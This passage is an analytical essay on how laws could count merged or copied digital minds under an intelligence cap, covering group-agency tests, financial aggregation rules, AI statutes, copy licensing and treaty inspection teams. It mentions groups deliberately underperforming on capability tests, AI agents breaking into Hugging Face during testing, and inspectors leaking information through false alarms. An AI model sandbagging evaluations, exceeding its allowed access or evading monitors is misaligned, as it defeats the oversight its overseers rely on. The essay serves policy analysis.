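Another reply is that experience has sharp boundaries even if behavior changes gradually. In that case, one tiny extra connection could turn 201 streams of experience into one while every robot went on saying almost what it had said before. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find it odd that experience could change so much when almost nothing else does. Even if this reply is correct, it wouldn't help enforce a cap, because no inspector could detect the boundary.

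They make their problem harder by supposing that all the robots share 999,999 experiences, produced by one processor, and that each has one more of its own, such as a barely noticeable circle at the edge of its vision. A prankster then switches off those private experiences. If 200 minds have become one, a trivial change has had an enormous effect. If there are still 200, they are having exactly the same experiences, produced by the same processor, and it is hard to say what makes them different minds. In a later paper, *When Counting Conscious Subjects* (2025), Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that we may count minds in whole numbers only because of the way typical vertebrates are built.

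Schwitzgebel argues in a chapter of *The Weirdness of the World* that the United States is probably conscious if materialism, the view that everything is physical, is true. His reasons include that the country processes huge amounts of information, represents itself and responds intelligently to its surroundings. If that is enough, a company such as Microsoft might be conscious too, though few people think that companies feel anything.

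Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* asks whether, if all of China formed one mind, China without one of its citizens would be another. A firm of a thousand people contains a thousand groups of 999. If each group counted as a mind, a regulator would have far too many to measure, and it seems arbitrary to test only one of them against the cap.

### When a group acts as one

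A regulator could ignore experience and ask whether the minds together form a group agent. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group agent must have beliefs and aims and a way of acting on them.

A group's beliefs can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors will launch a product only if it is both safe and profitable. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is safe but not profitable, and the third thinks it is profitable but not safe. A majority believes it is safe and a majority believes it is profitable, but only one director wants to launch it. To be consistent, the company has to overrule a majority on at least one of these questions. List and Pettit take problems like this as evidence that a group's attitudes aren't simply the sum of its members' attitudes.

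Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a mathematical test for whether a group is an agent. They start with a detailed model in which every member makes its own choices, then build a simpler one that replaces the members with a single agent pursuing one goal. The group counts as a collective agent if the simple model makes the same predictions as the detailed one, including about what would happen if someone changed the situation, for example by altering the rewards.

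Suppose two copies of a digital person each choose between an old tool and a new one. They earn 2 points if both choose the new tool, 1 point if both choose the old one, and nothing if they choose differently. They share the points, so they want the same thing.

Suppose first that each copy makes the best choice given what the other is doing. If both are using the old tool, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may keep using it forever. A single agent that controlled both choices would always pick the new tool. The simple model therefore predicts one outcome where the detailed model allows two, so the copies are not a collective agent.

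Now suppose each copy expects the other to adapt to whatever it chooses. Both then pick the new tool, as a single agent would, and they do count as a collective agent. Their aims are the same in both versions, so they become one agent because of how each expects the other to respond. Copies who know they think alike might form such expectations more easily than strangers would.

How a group makes decisions also affects whether it can be treated as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a thousand citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. When each country followed its median voter, the errors were 89 percent smaller than if they had assumed that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country,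 the errors were 9 percent larger than under that assumption, even though the citizens were the same. The demonstration was deliberately simple, and nobody has used the method to decide whether a real company is an agent.

This test has the great advantage that nobody needs to know what a group experiences to apply it. But it doesn't measure merging. The firm could count as one agent if it made decisions consistently, even though its employees lead separate lives. Albert and Bob could merge completely and still fail the test if their desires conflicted. Sotala and Valpola imagine two minds that merge to promote communism and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Ordinary people also have conflicting desires, so some individuals might not count as single agents under a strict version of the test either.

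### Who is responsible?

Courts already have to decide who made a promise and who broke it, so perhaps they could count minds by counting the parties they hold responsible. This test gives two answers for a firm, because the company can sign contracts and owe money as one party while its employees remain responsible for their own crimes.

The law gives no answer for merged minds without new rules. Sotala and Valpola ask whether a merged mind would have to honor contracts that one of its members signed before the merger, and who would owe the money if the merged mind signed a contract and then split back into two. Courts face a similar problem with dissociative identity disorder, in which a patient seems to have several personalities and one of them may not remember what another agreed to.

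The test is also circular. Whether Albert and Bob count as one party or two would depend on how the law treats them, so lawmakers can't use the test to decide how the law should treat them. If the answer depended on paperwork, Albert and Bob could avoid the cap by registering separately.

The table applies all five tests to the three cases.

| Test | Firm of a thousand employees | Thousand linked copies | Merged pair |
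|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | A thousand minds | Depends on the speed of the link | One, after the two sides learn to use the connections |
| Shared memory | A thousand, unless using the files becomes like remembering | One each morning, less clearly so by evening | One |
| Unified experience | Probably a thousand | Unknown | Probably one, but nobody could check |
| Unified aims | One agent if it decides consistently | One agent if the copies anticipate one another | One or two, depending on whether their aims conflict |
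| Legal responsibility | Both one and a thousand | Whatever the law decides | Whatever the law decides |

These disagreements matter less if lawmakers know which danger they want to prevent. If they fear a mind whose plans nobody else can understand, they should look at bandwidth and memory, which determine how much knowledge can be combined in one thought. Aims matter more if the concern is a large group that acts without internal dissent, since a thousand loyal copies could do so even if they communicated only by letter. A cap on individual intelligence addresses the first danger, so unified aims would be the wrong test of whether a group counts as one mind under the cap.

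### One mind with several voices

We can also make the opposite mistake and count several minds as one. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024) observe in *Counting subjects* that we normally assume each animal contains just one conscious individual, but some people question this. What looks like a single artificial mind may also be several.

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, one of them DeepSeek-R1. They found that the written reasoning often resembled a conversation, with questions, answers, objections and changes of viewpoint. An AI judge identified five perspectives in one chemistry solution, including a skeptical one that kept checking the others' assumptions, and seven in an attempt to rewrite a sentence. A comparable model that hadn't been trained to reason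 at length sounded like one person in both cases.

The conversation seems to help. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that was associated with expressions of surprise in dialogue, such as "Oh!". They strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 out of 25, 30, 3 and 4. The model questioned itself and changed its approach more often, and its accuracy rose from 27 to 55 percent. Strengthening other, randomly chosen conversational patterns helped much less.

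These voices are probably not separate minds. The researchers tested their judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of the number of speakers were close to the actual number. This shows that the judge can tell real people apart, but it might also count seven speakers in convincing dialogue that one novelist wrote for seven characters.

Still, the owner of an enormous mind might cite its voices to claim that it was really a team of a hundred small minds, each under the cap. A regulator would have to accept this claim if the test were the number of voices, but could reject it if the test were bandwidth, because all the voices come from the same network and each can draw on all the information stored there.

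### Just below the line

Suppose lawmakers use bandwidth as the test and treat two minds as one if they have a million or more connections between them. Albert and Bob would then stop at 999,999. They would get nearly all the benefit of a million connections, and the law would treat them as if they were not linked at all.

They could evade the rule more effectively by involving other people. A digital person with 999,999 connections to each of 200 others would have almost 200 million in total, about as many as join the two halves of a brain, yet no pair would break the rule. Any of the other tests would leave similar loopholes. If the law counted minds as one when they pooled all their memories, for example, people would pool all but a few trivial ones.

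A sharp line would therefore encourage people to create the kinds of minds that are hardest to count. That is a moral problem as well as a legal one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson point out that if we don't know how many persons such a system contains, we don't know how many would die if someone destroyed it.

A graded rule would count linked minds partly as one. Suppose that every link has a weight w, which is 0 for minds that communicate no faster than people talk and rises smoothly to 1 for minds that have merged completely. The law could then calculate

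counted size = a mind's own computing power + the sum of w × the computing power of each mind linked to it

If Albert and Bob each have a computing power of 1 and their link has a weight of 0.1, each has a counted size of 1.1. If they merge completely, the counted size is 2. With a ceiling of 1.5, Albert could have one link with a weight of 0.5 or ten links with a weight of 0.05 each. The woman with 200 links would now exceed the ceiling. If a link with 200 million connections has a weight of 1, and links with fewer connections have proportionally less, each of her links has a weight of about 0.005. Together they add 1, which brings her counted size to 2.

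This removes the incentive to stop just short of a million connections, because the millionth adds no more to the counted size than the one before it. People would still use as much of their allowance as possible, but they couldn't double the size of a mind without increasing its counted size.

They could look for other gaps, though, such as a long chain in which each digital person is linked to one neighbor on each side with a weight of 0.25. Everybody has a counted size of 1.5 or less, so the chain is legal however long it is. To prevent this, the law would also have to count indirect links. It could multiply the weights along the way, so that a neighbor's neighbor counts for 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06. Someone in the middle of a very long chain would then have a counted size of about 1.67, which is over the ceiling.

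The weights would be harder to set. The number of connections is a crude measure, since a few that carry important signals may do more to unite two minds than millions that carry trivial ones. People who wanted to merge would look for the connections that helped them most and added least to their counted size. Somebody would also have to measure every link, including those that are only a software change on a private computer. Sotala and Valpola doubt that laws against merging would have much effect if the advantages were great and the policing was hard. A sharp line has the same problem but is simpler to check.

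## How could a limit count a group as one?

Albert and Bob became hard to count only when somebody connected their brains. A thousand digital persons who email each other are still clearly a thousand persons, however much they achieve together. To limit what they can do as a group, a law needs an aggregation rule, which adds up the holdings or acts of several parties and treats the total as one party's.

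Lawmakers already have some practice with this, because people often find ways to stay under a limit separately and exceed it together.

### The Hunt family's soybeans

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as soybeans, at a fixed price on a later date. The US Congress concluded that heavy speculation in these contracts could cause harmful price swings, so it let a regulator limit how much any one person could hold. In 1977 the limit for soybeans was three million bushels.

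The brothers Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt each held the full three million bushels that January. In late February, Nelson ordered another 750,000 in his son's name, and a few days later he ordered 750,000 more for accounts he had opened for his three daughters. The children had no part in these orders, and their father lent them the money without interest. William's son soon began buying too, partly with his father's money. By mid-April the two brothers, five of their children and a family company held more than 23 million bushels, within the 24 million that eight separate limits would have allowed.

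In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nelson Bunker Hunt* (1979), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with the regulator that the Hunt family had broken the limit. The brothers had repeatedly traded on the same days, through the same broker and in nearly the same amounts, and an employee had prepared statements of their combined holdings. The court held that people who act together can violate the limit even if each is below it. The regulator didn't have to prove that they meant to exceed it or move prices.

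The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the regulator in the Hunt case, set out a later version of the rule in *Limits on Positions* (2017). A trader must add to her own holdings everything in any account whose trading she controls or in which she owns a share of 10 percent or more. People who trade under an agreement count as one person, even if the agreement is only implied. Someone who holds or controls several accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies" must also add those together.

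Most of the exemptions are for people who trade independently of each other. An investor who owns a trading company can leave out its holdings if neither knows what the other is trading and they use independently developed trading systems. They also need written procedures and separate premises to keep their information apart, and they can't share employees who make trading decisions. An insurance company that hires an outside manager can usually leave out what the manager trades on its behalf, but the manager's total for all clients has to stay under the limit. The rule on identical strategies overrides these exemptions. A separate exemption allows genuine hedging, such as when a grain merchant uses futures to protect herself against a fall in the price of grain she already owns.

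The obvious ways around the rule are to own 9 percent of something instead of 10, or to trade through friends and hope nobody can prove an agreement. Deciding which friends to count can be hard. In a CFTC case about corn trading in 1993, a judge combined a trader's accounts with those of the trader's wife, but the agency's enforcement staff wanted to include seven more relatives, friends and business associates.

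The rule on identical strategies comes closest of these provisions to a rule about copies, but the CFTC's staff barely enforce it. They have promised to recommend action only against people who willfully use such strategies to get around the limits, according to Ropes & Gray's *Welcome Relief CFTC Staff Extends No Action Relief on Position Aggregation Requirements* (2025). FindKnowDo's *CFTC Extends No Action Relief on Certain Position Aggregation Requirements* reports that three industry groups had asked the staff to extend this promise and other relief.

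### Shares and cash

Anyone who buys more than 5 percent of a class of a public company's voting shares generally has to disclose it, so that other shareholders know control of the company may be about to change. Under section 13(d)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act, people who act as a group to acquire, hold or sell shares count as one person. If four funds with 2 percent each agree to vote together, they are a group with 8 percent and have to report. This is true even if they have no written agreement and never intended to form a group (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

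Exceeding 5 percent is legal, but hiding it carries a penalty. A limit on groups of digital persons could work the same way, requiring a large group to register and accept inspections instead of breaking up.

Shareholders who exchange views do not form a group unless there is also some sign of coordination towards a common purpose, such as an informal arrangement, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Adopts Significant Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the rule. LexBlog describes a limited exemption for investors who buy shares directly from the company in a private sale.

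A "wolf pack" is one way to stretch these rules. An investor who is about to announce a large stake tips off others, who buy shares before the price rises and can later be expected to support her. The SEC considered a rule that would have treated people who bought shares after such a tip as members of a group. Sullivan & Cromwell's *SEC Adopts Rule Amendments to Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (2023) reports that the SEC did not adopt this rule. The SEC still looks at all the circumstances, so a tip may be evidence of a group without being enough to establish one.

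Investors can also exploit reporting deadlines. Buyers used to have ten days to report after crossing 5 percent, and some kept buying until the deadline. Certain institutions had to report only if they were above 5 percent at the end of the year, so they could hold more for months and drop below the threshold in December. The SEC (2023) gave these as reasons for shortening the deadlines.

The ban on splitting up cash transactions is different because it depends on motive. American banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, which helps the government detect tax evasion, money laundering and drug trafficking, as The Federal Criminal Attorneys' *Title 31 U.S. Code 5324* explains. To avoid a report, a drug dealer with $90,000 might make ten deposits of $9,000, or have ten people make one each. Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324* calls this "smurfing".

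Courts in some parts of the country did not treat breaking up transactions to avoid reporting requirements as a crime, so Congress banned it in 1986, according to the Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies to anyone who does this "for the purpose of evading" those requirements. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum sentence as five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases.

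A restaurant owner who deposits $9,000 every week because that is what her customers pay in cash has done nothing wrong, while the dealer can go to prison for identical deposits. Judging deposits by their purpose protects honest people, but it requires prosecutors to prove that purpose. A careful criminal will make that harder by varying the amounts, using several banks and keeping quiet about the reason.

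### What a group limit could measure

Bushels, shares and dollars are easier to add up than minds. To limit a group of minds, a law could measure the computing power one party controls, the number of running copies of one person, the bandwidth between minds, or what the group has shown it can do.

The most direct way to extend an individual cap to a group is to limit the group's total computing power. Suppose the individual cap is 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, the low end of the estimates that Sotala cites for running a brain emulation. A group limit of 10<sup>21</sup> would then let one party direct a thousand minds at the cap, or two thousand at half of it. The limit should apply to whoever directs the minds, not whoever owns the machines. Otherwise, the operator of a large data center could break the law by having too many customers.

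Deciding which agreements should count is harder. Nearly everyone is linked to others through a chain of agreements, so a rule that counted every agreement, even two firms' contracts with the same office cleaner, would eventually treat the whole economy as one group. The commodity and securities rules avoid this by counting only agreements about trading futures or holding shares. A group limit would need a similar restriction, perhaps to agreements to pool minds for military work or for designing better minds.

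Even with good definitions, a group's computing power is a weak indicator of how well the group uses it. A thousand minds that all make the same mistakes may be worse at judging a plan than twenty that don't.

A limit on running copies targets the special danger of a lineage, a group of copies with a common origin, whose members may all obey the same order or want the same thing. To enforce it, an inspector would need to know only which copies share an origin, not who gives the orders or who has agreed to what. The limit would have to apply at every moment, because a lineage could otherwise pause many of its copies the night before an inspection. It would also have to include edited copies, or owners would evade it by changing a memory or two in each one.

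A ceiling on bandwidth could stop capped minds from merging, but it would do little to limit organizations, which need little communication. If all 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem worked the whole time, each sent about three messages an hour. The agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face each exchanged about 60 messages and files over several days. A ceiling low enough to prevent coordination at these rates would also prevent digital persons from having a conversation.

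The last option is to measure the danger directly. Examiners could list things that no private group should be able to do, such as designing a mind above the cap or breaking into a well-defended power grid, and test whether a group can do them. This approach would allow a bakery to run fifty thousand digital bakers, which a limit on computing power would forbid.

But a group that wants to pass can deliberately do badly on the test. Its abilities may also change when it reorganizes. By the time it fails, it is already dangerous. Testing can also cause harm, as OpenAI's did when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

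### Ten thousand copies

Suppose 10,000 copies of one digital person each run at the cap. Together they use 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second, ten times the group limit. Suppose also that a separate rule allows at most a thousand running copies in any lineage.

At first, one firm employs all the copies and owns the hardware they run on, so the limit on computing power under common control clearly applies. It would still apply if the firm divided the copies among twenty subsidiaries, with 500 in each, because the firm would own all the subsidiaries.

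It might then ask for an exemption like the CFTC's and promise that the subsidiaries will share no staff, files or plans. That exemption makes sense for human traders, who often make different decisions if they can't consult one another. But twenty offices staffed by copies of the same individual may make the same decision without communicating. A rule like the one on identical strategies would deal with this only if officials enforced it more firmly than the CFTC's staff do.

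Suppose the firm frees the copies and gives each her own hardware. Nobody owns or employs anybody else, but they remain completely loyal to one another. By the ownership test, they are 10,000 separate parties with one mind each.

A rule about agreements might still treat copies as a group. A court could look for the kinds of evidence it found against the Hunts, such as interest-free loans and a list of everyone's combined holdings. But copies who know how the others think may not need to arrange anything, because each can work out what the rest would want and do it. US competition law has a similar difficulty when companies raise prices together because each expects the others to follow. This is not by itself an agreement to fix prices.

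Prosecutors could also argue that the firm freed the copies to avoid the limit, just as the dealer split his deposits. If the copies had been asking for their freedom for years, that motive would be hard to prove, and punishing the firm would perhaps be wrong. A limit on the number of running copies avoids these problems because it applies to the lineage whether or not its members have an owner, an agreement or a bad motive.

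Finally, suppose the copies drift apart over fifty years. They work in different fields, disagree about politics and publish whatever they discover, and most have never met. They are probably no more dangerous than 10,000 other people, but the lineage limit still applies because they all descend from one original. Ten friends, however, could each contribute a thousand copies to one army without exceeding the limit.

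The table shows how each kind of rule would treat these cases. The last column adds 10,000 digital persons who have no common origin but also publish their work.

| Rule | Copies employed by one firm | Independent but loyal copies | Copies who have become strangers | Unrelated strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power under common ownership or control | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
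| Computing power pooled by agreement | Applies | Applies if someone can prove an agreement | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Ban on splitting up to avoid a limit | Applies if the firm splits for that reason | Applies if the firm freed them for that reason | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Running copies in one lineage | Applies | Applies | Applies, although they don't work together | Does not apply |
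| Bandwidth between minds | Applies only if they link their minds closely | Applies only if they link their minds closely | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Demonstrated dangerous capability | Applies if the firm fails the test | Applies only if examiners know whom to test together | Nobody to test as a group | Nobody to test as a group |

The loyal copies are the hardest case that a group limit should cover, and only the lineage rule reliably covers them. But that rule applies regardless of what the copies do, which is also why it is unfair to the strangers.

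### What AI laws count

Governments have already had to choose a unit for regulating AI. The European Union's AI Act focuses on the model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model doesn't deserve this label, and the European Commission can apply the label to a model below the threshold.

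The threshold covers only the computation used to make a model, so a developer that trains one model has the same duties under this test whether it runs one copy or a million. Each of the 10,000 copies in the example performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. Together they would perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about 17 minutes of ordinary thinking, and none of those would count toward the threshold. A model-based law is therefore close to an individual cap, and it also fails to limit what many copies can do together.

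California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, sets one threshold for models and another for companies. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but reserves its heaviest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These duties include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that have the same owner, so a developer can't avoid the duties by moving revenue to a subsidiary. The CFTC's control test is the same kind of aggregation rule. New York's RAISE Act also singles out large developers.

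Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would go further. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, they argue that governments should regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than particular models or uses. The law could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development each year. One reason is that training computation is an unreliable guide to what a model can do, partly because developers can also improve its answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it. Another is that some risks depend on how a company behaves as a whole, such as how well it protects its secrets and how it uses its models internally.

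These arguments apply well to the firm with 10,000 copies. The firm is dangerous because of how many minds it has and what it tells them to do, and an inspector who examined one copy would learn about neither. An entity-based law would direct her to the firm instead.

It works less well for the loyal copies, because there is no company to regulate. They share no budget that could exceed a spending threshold, and a lineage devoted to a cause might have hardly any revenue. Dangerous groups can also be small and poor. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an industry whose most advanced developers are large companies that need enormous amounts of money, and that description might not hold in a world of cheap copies.

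The AI Act's threshold creates a presumption that a developer can try to rebut, and the same approach would improve the lineage rule. A law could presume that more than a thousand running copies of one person are a single group unless they show that they aren't. The copies who drifted apart could point to fifty years of separate jobs, bank accounts and political opinions. The loyal copies would have a harder time, though they could try to fake evidence of disagreement.

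### Regulating who may be copied

All of these rules are ways to count a group that already exists. A government could instead control how people make copies, and Bostrom and Shulman give several reasons to do so in their *Propositions*.

One reason to limit the reproduction of digital people is that mass-produced voters would otherwise force a democracy to give up one person, one vote. A basic income for everyone would also require such limits in the short run, since a digital person who doubled every week would have more than a thousand claims to it after ten weeks. Another concern is the welfare of the copies themselves. Firms and states that create minds for profit may lack the feelings that make most parents care for their children, so the law would have to prevent the creation of minds whose lives wouldn't be good enough.

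None of these reasons concerns how intelligent a group may become, and Bostrom and Shulman don't suggest a maximum number of copies. But a license to copy would produce the records that a lineage limit needs. Officials could also refuse permission before the group exists, so they wouldn't have to decide what to do with nine thousand surplus people.

Some owners would make copies illegally anyway. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the resulting minds might have less political power than similar minds with a lawful origin, even though they have the same moral status. This would remove much of the incentive to stuff an electorate, but not the incentive to build a secret army or laboratory, because an illegal copy who can't vote can still fight or do research.

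The threat of prison may not deter a lineage whose members would sacrifice themselves for a common aim. Bostrom and Shulman say legal penalties might have to target the group's goals, or whoever created the group. For example, if a lineage exists to spread a religion, a court could confiscate the money saved for missionaries.

They also suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities. A person is responsible today for what she did ten years ago, even if she has changed a great deal, and two recent copies may be more alike than she and her past self are. This would give courts a basis for treating a lineage of copies as one party.

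The comparison is weak, though, because the woman of ten years ago made the decision and is the reason the woman of today exists. A copy in Lisbon had no influence over what another copy did in Oslo after they separated. It seems fair to hold both copies responsible for a promise their original made before the copying, but much less fair to punish one for the other's later crimes.

Counting a group as one would require knowing what happens inside private computers. Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to govern all hardware that could house digital minds. To protect privacy, a digital mind could inspect a computer with full access, report whether a crime is taking place, and then forget everything else. If its source code were public, anyone could check that it worked as promised. But Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that encryption might make some things easier to hide.

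They also point out that no single state can do much about a group of minds with the same aims once it spreads across many countries. If twenty countries each allowed a thousand copies per lineage, all 10,000 copies in the example could run legally with 500 in each country, so a treaty would have to count copies across countries.

### Groups that nobody runs

The 10,000 strangers who publish their work don't break any rule based on control, however well it is drafted, because nobody controls them. A research community pools what its members know, but it has no owner, and most of its members have never agreed to anything with one another.

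Research on uranium in 1939 shows how serious this gap could be. In January, chemists in Germany reported that they had split uranium, and laboratories in several countries confirmed it within weeks. The physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build a bomb and asked colleagues elsewhere to keep further results secret. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris declined, and that spring it published evidence that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons, which make a chain reaction possible. The only agreement anyone had proposed was to stop sharing results. An aggregation rule that looked for people working together under an agreement would therefore have been more likely to flag Szilard's side than the physicists who were jointly working out how to start a chain reaction.

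Markets pool knowledge differently, through prices. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of a sudden shortage of tin. When the price rises, people all over the world use less tin, and most of them never learn whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Their separate decisions solve a problem that no office could solve as quickly. The participants don't need to trust one another, share an aim, or even know that they are cooperating.

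Lawmakers could add all these people together anyway, but that would defeat the purpose of most aggregation rules. The CFTC limits the Hunts so that other soybean traders can still compete with them, without combining everyone's holdings. If the danger is that one group will overpower the rest, having many independent minds is part of the protection. Publication also helps, because it tends to shrink any one group's lead.

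This is reassuring about domination but not about weapons. If the strangers publish a design for a mind far above the cap, or a recipe for a plague, they give it to their defenders and to everyone else at once. A group limit could apply later, when a reader assembled enough minds and hardware to use it. But if a single capped mind could use it with a modest laboratory, doing so would not exceed any group limit.

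## What would limits on organizations cost, and what are the alternatives?

A court may use an aggregation rule to count 10,000 loyal copies as one group, but to disband them, someone has to find them, get into the data centers where they run and stop them if they resist. Doing that to a group at the legal limit probably requires an organization larger than the limit allows.

### The enforcer is an organization too

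A cap on individuals alone would be easier to enforce than one that also limited groups. Capped police officers can make up for their lower individual intelligence by working in large numbers, provided they act before an illegally enlarged mind gets too far ahead. They couldn't do this as easily if a group limit also applied to them. If nobody, including the police, could direct more than a thousand digital persons, a police force of that size might manage to stop one equally large illegal group. But it couldn't also watch all the legal groups, and any two full-sized ones would outnumber it if they joined forces.

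Lawmakers could exempt the state, as they usually do with weapons, but then no other organization could match it. Shulman suspects that rules about emulations would be hard to enforce without emulated police officers, and that these officers might have to form a superorganism to keep their values stable. The police would then be the kind of group that the limit was supposed to prevent.

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* treats the state as a special case because of its size and its monopoly on the legitimate use of force. The state is restrained today partly because officials and soldiers sometimes refuse orders or carry them out slowly. In 2024, for example, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Once AI systems replace such people, nobody may be left to refuse, and the same would be true if well-chosen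 copies replaced them.

Lawmakers might divide the exempt power. Fisher argues in *Liberty by Design* that new laws alone can't control an executive branch that has superintelligence, and that the legislature and the courts need AI of their own to oversee it. In a world of digital persons, a parliament might employ as many auditors as the president has police officers. But auditors can only report what they find, and their findings, like court rulings today, matter only if enough of the people with guns respect them.

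An unmatched enforcer also worries other countries. Duettmann (2024) warns in *Gaming the Future* that anyone who expects a rival to soon become unbeatable has a reason to attack first, even if the rival could never have succeeded. Zweibelson (2023) writes in *The Singleton Paradox* that an AI that makes decisions for whole societies might end war or set off a catastrophic one.

### Inspectors that no side controls

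Shulman suggests a way for rival powers to enforce a rule without either of them owning the enforcer. He imagines two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from its own lineage. They sign a treaty against some dangerous technology, which could be, for example, minds above an intelligence cap.

Both states contribute copies to every inspection team. The team runs inside a program whose code is public, so each side can check that it protects the inspectors from tampering. Both sides can also examine everything the inspectors see and hear. The team then goes into each country and tests people for violations. Every member has her own way of alerting the outside world, so one side's inspectors can't silence the other's. Apart from that, the team may send only short, public messages, which leave little room for hidden information. At regular intervals the inspectors return to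 an earlier saved state and forget what they have seen.

The usual reason for refusing inspectors is that they may be spies, and the limits on messages and memory address this concern. If a team could report only "compliant" or "violation" once a day, a traitor willing to raise false alarms could smuggle out 365 yes-or-no answers a year, enough for about 46 letters of text.

Mixed teams would also be harder to fool, because a government can practice its lies on saved versions of its own lineage but doesn't have the other side's file.

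However, an inspector who forgets her last visit can't notice that a laboratory has grown a little every month, and if she keeps notes, she creates the record the host is afraid of. The team also only detects violations, and detection comes too late if the violator is already stronger than everyone else.

The arrangement protects the two governments from each other but does nothing for the people they inspect, who are not parties to the treaty. If both governments wanted, a team that can test every citizen for forbidden weapons could also test for forbidden opinions. Shulman acknowledges that the same police could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Human tyrannies often end because the ruler dies or the guards stop believing in the regime, but an inspector who returns to the same saved state every month won't stop believing in it.

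Permanence would be a problem even for a good constitution. The American constitution of 1789 required the return of people who had escaped from slavery, and inspectors who enforced the original text forever would still be sending them back. If the inspectors accepted amendments, whoever controlled the amendment procedure would control the inspectors.

Shulman takes these risks seriously but still sees a case for the teams. He expects that without some coordination, competition would force lineages to accept edits that raise output but risk insanity or changed values, because any lineage that refused would fall behind.

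### What large groups are for

Even if someone could enforce a group limit safely, it would forbid many useful things, most obviously in science. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that deep breakthroughs are more likely to come from groups of AI agents with different knowledge and ways of thinking than from single superintelligent agents. They draw on research about complex systems, organizations and the history and methods of science. If they are right, limiting groups would hinder discovery more than limiting individuals would.

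Their argument is about diversity, however, and a group of a thousand can be very diverse. A limit does the most harm where the work needs many people. A 2015 paper measuring the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had more than 5,000 authors. A project that takes ten thousand experts ten years would take a group of a thousand at least a century. Separate groups could shorten this by dividing the project and publishing their results for one another. That works for particle physics but works badly for research that shouldn't be published, such as detailed work on stopping engineered plagues.

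How much a country's limits on organizations would weaken its defense depends on what other countries do. If economies doubled as fast as Shulman expects, a small handicap would soon matter. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One economy doubles every three weeks, and the other, whose organizations are limited, doubles every four. After a year the first economy is 20 times as large as the second. The second country would then have to abandon its limits or depend on the first country's goodwill. A treaty would avoid this if both sides obeyed it, but checking that they did would again require inspectors.

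Disasters require large groups at short notice. In an epidemic whose cases double every three days, cases would grow about 25-fold during a two-week wait for permission to exceed the limit. A law could allow exceptions in emergencies, but governments have abused emergency powers before. After a fire in the German parliament building in February 1933, Hitler's government suspended civil liberties by emergency decree and never restored them. The exception could expire automatically, but if a state had made 50,000 digital nurses by copying, it would no longer be allowed to direct them all. They would at least need computers to run on and a way to support themselves.

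### Limiting a group's share

A country that wants large laboratories but fears that one group will overpower the rest could limit each group's share of the world's total capability instead of its absolute size. That danger depends on how large a group is compared with the rest. A share limit also doesn't need updating as the world grows.

Miller, Peterson and Duettmann argue that a participant's share of the world matters because someone with a small share depends on many others, and so benefits from rules that keep dealings voluntary. Once a participant is nearly as large as everyone else combined, she may no longer need those rules.

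Competition law works partly in this way. In 1963 the US Supreme Court blocked a merger that would have given one bank at least 30 percent of the business in the Philadelphia area. Much of the argument was about which area and which kinds of business to count. A share of total capability would be even harder to calculate, because a regulator would need to know what every other group in the world could do.

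She would also have to check often. If a lineage with 1 percent of the world's digital persons doubled every week while the number of others stayed the same, it would make up more than half of the total after seven weeks.

The main objection to limiting each group's share is that a small share can be enough to do terrible harm. A group with 1 percent of a vast economy might build a plague as easily as one with all of a small economy, and the limit lets each group grow as the economy grows. Groups can also combine, and eleven groups with 5 percent each would together hold a majority.

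### Letting organizations check one another

The science-fiction writer David Brin doubts that human regulators could keep up with much faster minds. In the WIRED article *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, he argues that making powerful people compete and expose one another's cheating is the only method that has ever restrained them. Lawyers do this in court, companies in markets and scientists in journals. Brin calls this method reciprocal accountability and wants to apply it to AI.

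Brin's plan requires separate AIs of roughly equal strength. Each of the more capable ones would keep a "soul kernel", a record that proves its identity, in a specific piece of hardware. Others could check this record and refuse to deal with anyone who lacked one. Less capable AIs would need a stronger one to vouch for them. An AI that exposed wrongdoing would earn more memory, computing power or access to physical resources. AIs could then continue to understand the AIs they monitored, because they would be the same kind of mind.

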